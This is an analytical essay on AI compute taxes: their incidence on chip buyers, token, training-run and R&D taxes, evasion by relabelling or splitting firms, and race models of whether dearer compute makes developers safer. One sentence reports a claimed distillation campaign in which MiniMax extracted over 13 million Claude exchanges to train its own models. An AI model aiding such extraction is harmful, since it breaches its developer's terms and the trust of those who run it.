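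In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute, even though it cost significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts and helped push the company into an operating loss. Because Anthropic pools its capacity, outsiders can't tell whether customers or researchers used the more expensive compute.

Long contracts would also protect frontier developers for a while. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute. Anthropic can easily cancel few of the main deals listed by Tom's Hardware. Unless those contracts let suppliers pass on a new tax, people who rent chips by the hour would face the higher price first.

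### What other users would lose

ITIF expects a compute tax to raise costs in drug development, epidemiology, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and to discourage smaller firms most. felipecalerof similarly argues that limits on data centres would affect systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and carries little of the risk that worries people about frontier AI. Neither estimates how much useful work would be lost.

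If frontier R&D takes 30 per cent of the chips, other users account for about $300 billion of Nvidia's $430 billion in annualised data-centre sales. If a 100 per cent tax doubles the price and the price elasticity of demand is 1, those users would buy half as many chips and pay roughly $150 billion a year in tax.

Users also lose the value of the chips they no longer buy. With an elasticity of 1, those chips were worth 69 per cent (ln 2) of the old spending and would have cost 50 per cent of it. The net loss, which economists call a deadweight loss, is therefore 19 per cent of the old spending, or about $58 billion a year. The government can return the $150 billion to users, but it cannot recover the $58 billion.

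If the number of chips is fixed, sellers absorb the tax and this loss is zero. If some of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for the chips, such as patients who get a new drug sooner, the loss is larger than calculated.

### Customers help to pay for the next model

A tax that mostly cut inference could still slow training, because revenue from inference customers helps pay for training. Anthropic needs its revenue to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup what it has promised to spend on compute, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion that quarter and that its growth had slowed. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion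 a year once suppliers deliver the capacity.

In the short run, investors' money weakens this link. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, which would pay for more than ten years of R&D compute at the pace of early 2026. But the reserve is much smaller relative to what Anthropic has already ordered, with about $70 billion of its commitments due within twelve months. A fall in revenue might leave the next training run unchanged but still force cuts in later ones. Those cuts could come sooner if investors expected the tax to last and refused to put in more money.

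felipecalerof describes the effect as friction in the loop that runs from revenue to investment to R&D. Such friction is hard to control. A legislature could not know in advance whether a given loss of sales would delay a model by a month, a year or not at all.

### When inference is part of development

Developers now need inference to build models, which complicates the obvious remedy of taxing training and leaving inference alone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Producing those attempts is inference, and Denain and Wu treat this kind of training as inference-heavy when they estimate its cost.

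Developers also run finished models to do research and write software. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). An exemption for all inference would leave this work untaxed, even though some of it helps build the next Claude.

Even sales to outside customers can contribute to training. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax ran a campaign to extract more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's chips were doing ordinary inference, but the answers became another company's training data.

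A tax that distinguishes between uses therefore has to depend on who gets the output and what they do with it, not just on the type of calculation.

### Why separate rates could work in a shortage

When the number of chips is fixed, a flat tax doesn't reduce purchases, but a tax on R&D alone could still move chips out of R&D.

Say there are 100 chips in the world, with 30 in frontier R&D and 70 elsewhere, and that both groups have an elasticity of 1. The government charges R&D users a 100 per cent tax and everyone else nothing. Let *p* be the seller's new price as a fraction of the old one. All 100 chips still find buyers, so

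30 ÷ (2*p*) + 70 ÷ *p* = 100

and *p* is 0.85. R&D users pay 70 per cent more than before and buy 18 chips instead of 30. Everyone else pays 15 per cent less and buys 82. With an elasticity of only 0.25 for R&D, its chips still fall by about 15 per cent.

This is a large advantage over a flat tax while supply is tight, and it makes chips cheaper for hospitals and small firms. It depends on the government knowing which chips are used for R&D.

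### A tax on tokens

A token tax falls on everyday use and leaves training untaxed. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage surcharge on the tokens that an AI company bills, mainly to replace lost tax revenue and limit economic harm. Many of Anthropic's customers already pay by the token, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). But the surcharge would apply only to final consumers and exempt business purchases. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses, so the surcharge would do little to reduce the income that pays for training.

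In Irwin and colleagues' design, the cloud company that supplies the chips checks the developer's token count against its own records. If that fails, the developer pays a standard amount based on average use of similar models. As a last resort, auditors get access to the model itself. Irwin and colleagues admit that researchers haven't yet worked out how to do the first two steps reliably.

A developer can cheat a tax on tokens by dividing the same text into fewer tokens when it reports to the tax authority, or by hiding the tokens a model produces while reasoning. A company can also avoid the tax by running an open model on its own machines, where no cloud company keeps a record.

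A badly designed tax on use could make AI development more dangerous. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers a fixed charge each time a program calls a model. He argues that users would want more from each call, which would encourage developers to train the most powerful model possible. A charge proportional to tokens or compute would avoid most of this problem.

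### A tax on large training runs

In the same 2023 post, Mowshowitz proposes a tax on training runs that rises faster than the size of the run. A simple version would be proportional to training FLOP raised to the power 1.5, so the tax on a run ten times larger would be about 32 times as high. The tax on smaller models for everyday use would be relatively low.

To calculate the bill, the tax authority needs to know the number of chips, the length of the run, each chip's maximum speed, and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice (utilisation). At 30 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips of the type Denain and Wu use in their estimates would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 days.

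The cloud company could confirm the number of chips and the dates, but it might have to rely on the developer's figure for utilisation. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in their estimates of ordinary training. Across that range, the tax on the same chips over the same 39 days would vary by a factor of 3.6. Auditors would need the developer's internal logs to narrow the range.

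A rising rate also gives developers a reason to split runs. A developer would pay 29 per cent less tax on two runs of half the size than on one large run. It might train several parts of a system separately and combine them, or describe the later stages of training as a new model. The law would have to base the tax on the total training that contributed to a model, without charging twice for a base model that several products share.

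Mowshowitz argues that this tax is still easier to enforce than a tax on use, because large runs are easier to find and officials who come across a powerful model can ask whether its developer paid. He also expects people who try to avoid the tax to do so in safer ways, presumably by training smaller models. I think the developer should have to pay before the run starts, because collecting the tax afterward would be too late if the model is dangerous.

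The larger weakness of taxing only final training runs is that most R&D compute is used outside them. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Under a tax on final runs alone, OpenAI could have owed less while spending far more on development.

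### A tax on all R&D compute

felipecalerof would tax the whole of a developer's R&D compute, at a rate that rises with the amount, and combine this with legal caps. The tax would cover experiments, failed runs and synthetic data. It would count FLOP, because he thinks developers could manipulate figures for spending or chip-hours more easily.

Officials could start with the developer's own records, since AI companies already track their compute closely. As a rough check, they could subtract the compute used to serve customers from the company's total. A dishonest company would label R&D as inference. felipecalerof adds a separate limit on training runs partly for this reason, because a huge run is harder to disguise. Developers could also split into several legal entities to stay in a lower tax band, so the authorities would have to count related companies as one.

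Some cases are unclear even if the company is honest. For example, staff might use the same model for both accounting and research. Under felipecalerof's rule, compute counts as R&D if the company controls it and the output benefits R&D in some way. That would include most reinforcement learning and automated research, but "in some way" could cover almost anything a company does with its own model.

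Financial accounts offer a useful check on companies that might relabel R&D compute as customer service to avoid a tax on R&D. Relabelling would raise the reported cost of serving customers, which companies that want to impress investors have a reason to keep low. If Anthropic had moved $1 billion of compute from R&D to customer service in its accounts for the first half of 2026, the share of revenue left after serving costs would have fallen from 85 to 79 per cent. The check would be weaker if the law let companies use different definitions for tax and for their published accounts.

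### Refunds for inference and science

A government could instead tax every chip at sale and refund the tax on approved uses. Suppose it charges $40,000 on a chip that will run for five years. That is about 91 cents an hour, which the owner could claim back for every hour the chip is used for certified customer service or scientific work.

Refunds shift the burden of proof from officials to chip owners. A tax on training requires officials to find runs that developers hide, whereas under a refund a chip stays taxed unless its owner shows how it was used. Mowshowitz notes that a tax on GPU hardware would also create a system for tracking it, which officials could use to check owners' claims.

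Cloud companies are best placed to keep the records, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. Irwin and colleagues say the largest cloud companies already collect data on how much compute each job uses and whether it is inference or pretraining. That data is enough to reject a claim for an ordinary training run, but not to distinguish a customer's coding agent from one that Anthropic uses to build the next Claude.

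Payment by an outside customer would be better evidence. A developer could still set up a friendly company to buy inference and hand back the results, so inspectors would need to know who the customers were. The companies that keep the records aren't independent either. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with compute, but they also invest in it and resell Claude, and Google trains frontier models on its own chips.

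Scientific work would need a different test, because a laboratory may have no customers. A public funding agency could certify projects when it awards grants and spot-check them later. This should work for a university that predicts protein structures, but less well for a company that trains a large biology model and plans to use the same methods in its next general-purpose model.

A refund for inference would also leave developers with most of their revenue from customers, which they could keep using to pay for training. A hospital that runs an open model on a few of its own machines might find that the paperwork costs more than the refund, and would then pay the full tax on a use the government did not mean to tax.

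## Whether the tax concentrates compute among the richest developers

A chip tax meant to slow the leading AI developers could leave them with a larger share of compute. A hospital facing the full tax might cancel its chip order, while a frontier developer facing the same rate might hardly change its plans. If most buyers respond similarly, the tax would reduce everyone else's compute more than the leading developers'.

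How much a buyer cuts its chip purchases depends on what it expects to earn from the chips and whether it can raise the extra money. Suppose a tax raises the price of a chip from $40,000 to $60,000. A developer that expects the chip to bring in $100,000 still buys it, but a start-up that expects $50,000 doesn't. Another start-up that expects $100,000 might still have to cancel its order because nobody will lend it the extra $20,000.

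### How one tax rate changes the shares

Say rich buyers take 70 of every 100 chips and have a price elasticity of 0.3. Everyone else takes 30 and has an elasticity of 1.5. If the price rises by 50 per cent, purchases become

rich buyers: 70 × 1.5^−0.3 = 62

other buyers: 30 × 1.5^−1.5 = 16

Rich buyers cut their purchases by 11 per cent and other buyers cut theirs by 46 per cent. Total purchases fall by 22 per cent, and the rich buyers' share rises from 70 to 79 per cent. Other buyers account for 14 of the 22 percentage points of the fall, although they bought less than a third of the chips before the tax.

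The tax changes the shares only because the two groups have different elasticities. If both had the same elasticity, rich developers would keep 70 per cent of the compute however high the tax went. The shares also change less when sellers absorb part of the tax. In this example, with a supply elasticity of 0.25, a 100 per cent tax would raise the buyers' price by only 22 per cent, and the rich developers' share would reach 75 per cent. A tax that starts during a shortage does little at first to concentrate compute or to slow AI, because sellers absorb much of it.

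The elasticities here are invented, and no one appears to have published separate estimates for rich and poor chip buyers. Data on who owns chips and how they pay for them can at least show who could keep buying after the tax.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Rental prices only began to surge in autumn 2025, so expensive compute can't explain much of that increase. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue.

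Epoch AI found that Google owns more compute than anyone else, mainly because of the TPUs it designs itself. A tax on Nvidia's sales would miss TPUs, so the law would have to cover in-house chips too. Even then, a percentage tax would collect less on a TPU than on an equally powerful GPU if the TPU's taxable price left out Google's design work. A fixed charge per unit of computing capacity would avoid this.

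The five companies would also keep the chips they bought before the tax, while a newcomer would pay the taxed price for every chip. This advantage would shrink quickly if the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, since untaxed chips would make up only 16 per cent of it after two years.

Use is less concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five frontier developers used in December 2025, counted as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

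| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | rents from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | rents from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | mostly its own |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38 per cent, of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were in operation. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. A university that rents from Amazon uses chips that Amazon owns, so a rise in Amazon's share of ownership doesn't by itself mean that fewer people have access to compute.

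### How the largest companies and the developers pay

Murugaboopathy (2026) reports in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* that the five largest owners invested more than their operations brought in during the first nine months of 2026, for the first time in records going back to 2011. They cut share buybacks by 83 per cent, and Amazon took on $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter. Companies that cut buybacks before chip purchases probably have a low elasticity of demand for chips.

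These companies now have smaller shareholder payouts to cut if chip prices rise. Their payouts came to $50.6 billion over the nine months. If half of their $556.9 billion of capital spending went on chips, a 50 per cent price rise would have added about $139 billion, and stopping all payouts would have covered little more than a third of that.

Some of these companies can still borrow on very good terms. At the end of October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and received orders for about $115 billion, according to Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026). It pays only 1.05 percentage points more than the US government on the longest-term bonds. Meta has had a harder time. The rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on Meta's credit rating to negative, and Meta announced plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares.

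Anthropic relies on other companies' credit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan package for Google TPUs. A company called AI XPV Platform, set up for this deal, borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chip company Broadcom has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5 per cent. (Holders of the unsupported debt also get their money back last, which explains part of the gap.)

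On a $40,000 chip paid off over five years, the higher interest rate adds about 8 per cent to the yearly payment. A 50 per cent rise in the chip's price adds 50 per cent to the payment at either rate. A low interest rate therefore protects a buyer less than being able to borrow more does. If prices were 50 per cent higher, buying the same TPUs would require about $17 billion of extra debt.

Epoch AI argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's chips and data centres, under a plan Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic offered in its $90.4 billion share sale (Asianet Newsable, *Amodei Highlights Computing Power, Capex Dilemma Ahead Of Anthropic IPO*, 2026). But The Information calls capital the main bottleneck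 in its introduction to a panel of executives from the smaller cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Both could be right, because a famous developer with a rich supplier behind it can raise money that a small company can't.

### What start-ups and universities can afford

In early 2026 the price of an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. That is close to the 50 per cent rise in the example. A university group with $100,000 could have rented eight of these chips for 27 weeks at the old price and 18 weeks at the new one. The group has an elasticity of 1, like any buyer with a fixed budget.

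Small customers also have trouble with long contracts. CoreWeave required its smaller customers to sign for at least three years. At $4.08 an hour per chip, renting those eight chips for three years would cost about $860,000.

Start-ups have more money than universities, but most are far from the frontier. Hundreds have raised at least $100 million, while only five companies have been able to spend the billions that a leading model needs, according to Second Thoughts. At $4.08 per chip per hour, $100 million rents about 2,800 Blackwell chips for a year. Even if each did the work of five H100s, that would be less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's compute. A start-up of this size can't train a frontier model with or without a chip tax. The tax would instead raise the cost of its products, its specialised models and any research it does on other companies' systems.

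Public institutions had already lost much of their share of AI supercomputing power to companies before anyone in Congress proposed an AI tax. Companies' share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* (2025).

### If indebted frontier developers cut the most

OpenAI and Anthropic might be the price-sensitive buyers, because they depend heavily on investors. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and earned only $4.6 billion in revenue, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026). A 50 per cent increase in that whole bill would have added a cost equal to almost 80 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI has paid for part of its expansion with a $122 billion fundraise and is still far from profitable, Quartz (2026) reports.

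These companies would have an elasticity of 1 if investors refused to put in more money, because their budgets would be fixed, and above 1 if the tax led investors to put in less. If the two elasticities in the example were swapped, so that the buyers of 70 chips had 1.5 and the others had 0.3, the leaders' share would fall to 59 per cent and total purchases would fall by 35 per cent. In that case the tax would slow the frontier more and also spread compute more widely.

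Events in 2026 don't support this so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, even though rents were well above their January level. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of the rise in rents. But investors were enthusiastic and revenue was growing fast, which might not be true in the first year of a tax. Anthropic has warned that it may need more financing sooner than it expected, according to *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* in The Indian Express. Its contracts are long, so any cuts would have to come from new orders.

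Even if OpenAI and Anthropic cut their chip purchases the most, smaller companies might not get the chips. Google and Meta have advertising income and could take a larger share of frontier development. Some of Anthropic's financing makes this more likely. At Lake Mariner, a data centre under construction for Anthropic, the cloud company Fluidstack is the tenant, and Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying. If the tax pushed Anthropic into default and Fluidstack then missed its payments, Google could end up with the data centre.

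### Allowances, academic credits and rising rates

A government could exempt, say, the first 10,000 chips that each company buys. felipecalerof proposes a similar rule for his tax on R&D compute, which would apply only above a threshold so that small developers pay nothing. Large developers would get the exemption too, but they would still pay tax on every chip above the limit, so the exemption would hardly affect how many they order.

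In the example, rich buyers who pay 50 per cent more still cut their purchases from 70 chips to 62, while the exempt buyers still buy 30. The rich buyers' share falls to 67 per cent. Total purchases fall by 8 per cent instead of 22, but a government that wants to slow frontier development loses nothing, because the rich buyers cut as much as they would without the exemption.

Credits for academic users would be cheap. If universities accounted for 1 per cent of Nvidia's $430 billion in annualised data-centre sales, fully refunding a 100 per cent tax on their purchases would cost about $4.3 billion a year, compared with the $215 billion the tax might raise. The credit should reduce the price at the time of purchase, because a laboratory with a fixed grant can't wait a year for a refund. If a university rents its compute, the cloud company would have to pass the credit on.

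A tax rate that rises with a company's total holdings is harder to set correctly. Keeping the rich buyers' share of compute at 70 per cent while everyone else paid 50 per cent more would require raising the price for the rich by about 660 per cent, because price affects their purchases so little. Exempting small buyers prevents compute from shifting to the rich at a much lower tax rate.

Total holdings are also hard to define. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as the cloud company's and warns that outside investors may own part of the compute it lists under a technology company. If a tax also assigned rented chips to the cloud company, Anthropic would pay a low rate on the few chips it owns, while Amazon would pay the top rate even on chips it rents to start-ups and would probably pass the cost on to them. Anthropic also rents compute from xAI for $1.25 billion a month, according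 to Semafor's *What’s behind Anthropic’s $65B raise?*, and those chips would raise xAI's rate instead of Anthropic's. The rate therefore has to depend on who uses the chips.

Companies could also split up to stay below the threshold. Suppose the first 10,000 chips are tax-free and the rate above that is 100 per cent. A company that buys 100,000 chips at $40,000 each owes $3.6 billion, but if ten subsidiaries each buy 10,000, they owe nothing. Counting related companies as one wouldn't be enough, because a developer could lease each batch of 10,000 chips from a different company in which it holds no shares.

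Cloud resale creates the same problem. Ten small cloud companies could each buy 10,000 tax-free chips, saving up to $400 million in tax apiece, and rent them all to one developer. Such deals would look normal. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has signed dozens of compute contracts, some with former cryptocurrency miners, and Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out to its own customers. To stop developers from avoiding the tax this way, the government could charge every cloud company the full tax and give the allowance only to the final user. Each reseller would then have to report its customers, and the tax authority would have to add up each developer's compute across all resellers.

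### How rising rates help followers catch up

Any tax schedule that charges the leader a higher rate than its followers narrows the gap between them. Suppose that without the tax a leader would buy 100 chips and a follower 50, and that both have a price elasticity of demand of 0.5. The tax raises the price by 100 per cent for the leader and 25 per cent for the follower. The leader's purchases fall to 71 and the follower's to 45. If compute grows fivefold a year, the leader's advantage shrinks from 5.2 months to 3.4.

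felipecalerof makes the same objection to company-level caps, which hold back only the leaders and let followers converge. Followers also learn from published research and from what leaks out of the leading companies, so he suggests that limits on the whole field may be necessary as well. Whether a smaller lead is dangerous depends on how developers respond to competition, and some formal models find that a large lead lets the leader be more careful.

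### Whether fewer developers would be safer

A small number of capable developers is easier to supervise than a large number. It is much easier for inspectors to learn how three companies keep their compute records and secure their models than how thirty do, and a government that needs all the developers to stop only has to contact three companies.

But those few companies would have more power over their customers and the government. Anthropic and OpenAI together already receive about two-thirds of what American businesses spend on AI, according to Quartz. Competition still works to some extent, since OpenAI's share fell from 50 to 27 per cent while Anthropic's rose to 40. If a tax drove one of them out of the market, customers would lose much of the protection that competition gives them.

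Political power may be a bigger danger. The seven largest American technology companies are worth $22 trillion, nearly a fifth of the total value of the world's stock markets, and *Market Actors* links all but one of them closely to the growth of AI compute. Big Technology cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment accounts for half the growth in earnings per share at America's 500 largest listed companies. A government might hesitate to halt a training run if it expected the stock market to fall as a result.

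A tax leaves chips with the buyers who will pay the most for them. Economists usually count this as an advantage, but felipecalerof points out that it becomes a drawback if those buyers also create the most risk. Frontier developers may well do both.

The supervision argument applies only to companies that can build dangerous systems. Inspectors would have less to do if a chip tax reduced the number of frontier developers from five to three. But if the tax only priced out universities and small start-ups, inspectors would have the same number of frontier developers to watch, and fewer independent researchers could test those developers' models.

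## Whether dearer compute makes competing developers more careful

A chip tax that leaves every developer with less compute could make the next model safer or more dangerous, because it raises the cost of both safety work and making models more capable. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask which effect is larger when developers race for the same prize. Their answer depends on how much harder it gets to keep a model safe as it becomes more capable.

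### A race with two uses for compute

In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ):

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^−θ

Here *p* is how well the developer's system performs. Safety, *s*, is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so an *s* of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or a chance of 80 per cent. *A* and *B* describe how good the developer is at turning compute into safety and performance. The Greek letters are elasticities:

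- β is the percentage rise in performance from 1 per cent more performance compute.
- α is the percentage rise in safety from 1 per cent more safety compute.
- θ is the percentage fall in safety when performance rises by 1 per cent and safety compute stays the same.

If θ is zero, a stronger system is no harder to make safe. θ can be negative if only safe systems perform well in the market. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

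A developer's chance of winning the race, *q*, is its own performance divided by the total performance of all the developers. A developer that performs twice as well as its only rival therefore wins two times in three. Its expected profit is

σ × *q* − (1 − σ) × *d* − *r* × (*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

where σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, *d* is what a disaster would cost the developer, and *r* is the price of compute. The winner's prize is worth 1 and the losers get nothing. A chip tax raises *r*.

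In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so if two developers each have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one, the combined risk is 36 per cent. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster. In both versions, a developer that moves a chip from safety to performance improves its own chance of winning, while its rivals bear part of the added risk.

### When a higher price raises safety

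If the developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. Combining the two production functions shows why:

*s* = (*A* ÷ *B*^θ) × *X*ₛ^α × *X*ₚ^(−θβ)

Multiplying both kinds of compute by *c* multiplies *s* by *c*^(α − θβ). If θβ is larger than α, the exponent is negative, so less compute means more safety.

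If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles the result. A tax that halves both kinds of compute then multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 1.19 if θ is 1.5, and by 0.84 if θ is 0.5.

These figures assume that developers keep the same split between safety and performance, but in the model they adjust it. When safety improves, another safety chip is worth less to them, so they move some compute to performance. When safety gets worse, they move some to safety. Suppose two identical developers start with a combined risk of 36 per cent and would lose only the prize in a disaster (*d* = 0). If both make their best choices in the model, doubling the compute price cuts their compute roughly in half. The risk falls to 34 per cent if θ is 1.5 and rises to 39 per cent if θ is 0.5. With a fixed split and exactly half the compute, it would have fallen to 32 per cent or risen to 41 per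 cent.

The effect is even smaller when chips are scarce. If a 100 per cent tax cuts purchases by only 13 per cent, as it might in its first year, the odds change by about 3.5 per cent in either direction, even with a fixed split.

### Does safety take a growing share of compute?

The condition on θ means that a higher price helps if developers would have to devote a growing share of their compute to safety just to keep stronger models equally safe. To raise performance by 1 per cent, a developer needs 1 ÷ β per cent more performance compute. To keep its system as safe as before, it also needs θ ÷ α per cent more safety compute, which is the larger percentage when θ is greater than α ÷ β.

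Jensen and colleagues had little evidence on this. They cite two studies of language models, by Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Bai and colleagues in 2022. In both, results on some safety benchmarks improved with compute according to a power law, the form that Jensen and colleagues use in their equations. They also report that in the second study, helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as models got larger. They take this as a sign that cheaper compute might increase safety.

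That is weak support for cheap chips. The comparison uses the number of parameters (the internal numbers a model learns) rather than compute, though the two usually rise together. A larger model's better score also mixes the effects of scale and safety training, so it doesn't give α or θ separately. And a model that has learned to refuse offensive requests may still be dangerous in other ways. Making a model polite could get easier with scale while keeping it under control gets harder.

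Customers might keep θ low by refusing to buy unsafe systems. CNAS (2026) finds that demand for safety and security varies across AI companies' markets, depending on what customers in each have to lose. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data, but it has much less reason to pay for one that can't help a stranger build a weapon. The right θ for catastrophic risk could therefore be well above the value inferred from product sales.

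Safety work also needs people, but the model's only input is compute. If safety relies more on researchers' time than performance does, a chip tax makes safety cheaper relative to performance. The tax would make safety relatively more expensive if automated testing on thousands of chips became the main way to find faults.

### When rivals pay different prices

A chip tax may affect developers unequally, since the richest can keep buying chips when others can't. Exemptions would also change how much the tax affects each developer. Jensen and colleagues study such unequal effects by lowering the price of compute for one developer but not its rival.

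A large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants, provided *d* is above zero. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer stops worrying about performance and spends its cheap compute on safety. But unless θ is low, a small subsidy can make disaster more likely. The result for large subsidies also assumes that the prize is fixed. If a stronger system were worth more to the developer, for instance because it could charge more for it, the developer would keep pushing performance even without a rival.

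When one developer is better at producing performance, the choice of whom to subsidise depends on θ. If either developer can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise the weaker one when θ is low and the stronger one when θ is high enough. At low θ, both are willing to spend on safety, but a wider gap would push the weaker one to cut corners on safety. At high θ, a comfortable lead lets the stronger one spend less on performance. At very high values of θ in the paper's example, where the subsidy halves the price, subsidising neither is safest. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

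A tax rate that rises with a developer's size narrows the gap between leader and follower, while a flat tax can widen it. In this model, when θ is high, the higher price and wider gap under a flat tax both increase safety. When θ is low, both reduce safety if any developer can cause a disaster. The comparison is rough because the developers in Jensen and colleagues' model have no borrowing limits and differ only in price or productivity.

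*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that falling behind makes people take risks. In the experiment, pairs of people played a race of uncertain length. A safe move advanced a player 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps, but unsafe moves added to the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The data from 338 participants didn't support the preregistered hypotheses. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent nor players' attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they played unsafe.

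The findings about competition came from exploratory analysis. After an opponent's unsafe move, a participant's odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high, other things equal. The effect of falling behind was less certain and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. The setback in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

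Jensen and colleagues find that whether a government should favour the developer that cares most about safety depends on why it cares. If one developer correctly thinks safety is hard to achieve and its rival thinks it is easy, helping the first is better when their beliefs differ enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the two differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, helping the less worried one is often better, because it will cut safety to keep up if it is behind, and the more worried one won't cut it much. A tax authority would struggle to tell these two kinds of concern apart.

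### What a single round of the race leaves out

Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve their equations by hand, so they used a computer to find the developers' best choices for many combinations of values. They describe their claims as robust observations rather than mathematical proofs. The algebra for a fixed split is exact, but the claims about subsidies could fail for values they didn't test.

In the model, developers also can't enter or leave the race, and everyone chooses once, at the same time. If a tax drove a developer out or gave researchers another six months, the model wouldn't capture those effects.

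The number of developers matters a great deal in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, then

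safety = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With μ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, it drops to zero with two teams and 60 per cent with five. Compute has no price in this model, so a chip tax would reduce the danger only indirectly, for example by reducing the number of teams.

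In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how the number of firms and the resources each has affect the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks). More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. Below that number, firms expect to gain from building AGI, while above it they expect a loss but race anyway, because a rival's catastrophe would destroy them too.

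When few firms compete, extra resources may make the outcome safer because developers can put them into safety as well as speed, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Dziuda concludes that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". A chip tax could therefore help by pushing some firms out and then do harm by reducing the resources of the few that remain. The number of firms below which extra resources improve safety depends on the values used in the model, so five frontier developers might be above or below it.

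*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments. A chip tax that further delayed a firm already waiting too long would do little for safety and could deprive customers of a useful product.

### If safety improves with time

A tax can make the race safer even if θ is low, provided developers learn about safety just by having more time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) applies the 18-month model of AI-driven research from *Agreements Have a Clock* to three competing developers. In this version, safety knowledge builds up at a rate that depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, not the amount. Even with no compute devoted to safety, it builds up at half the normal rate.

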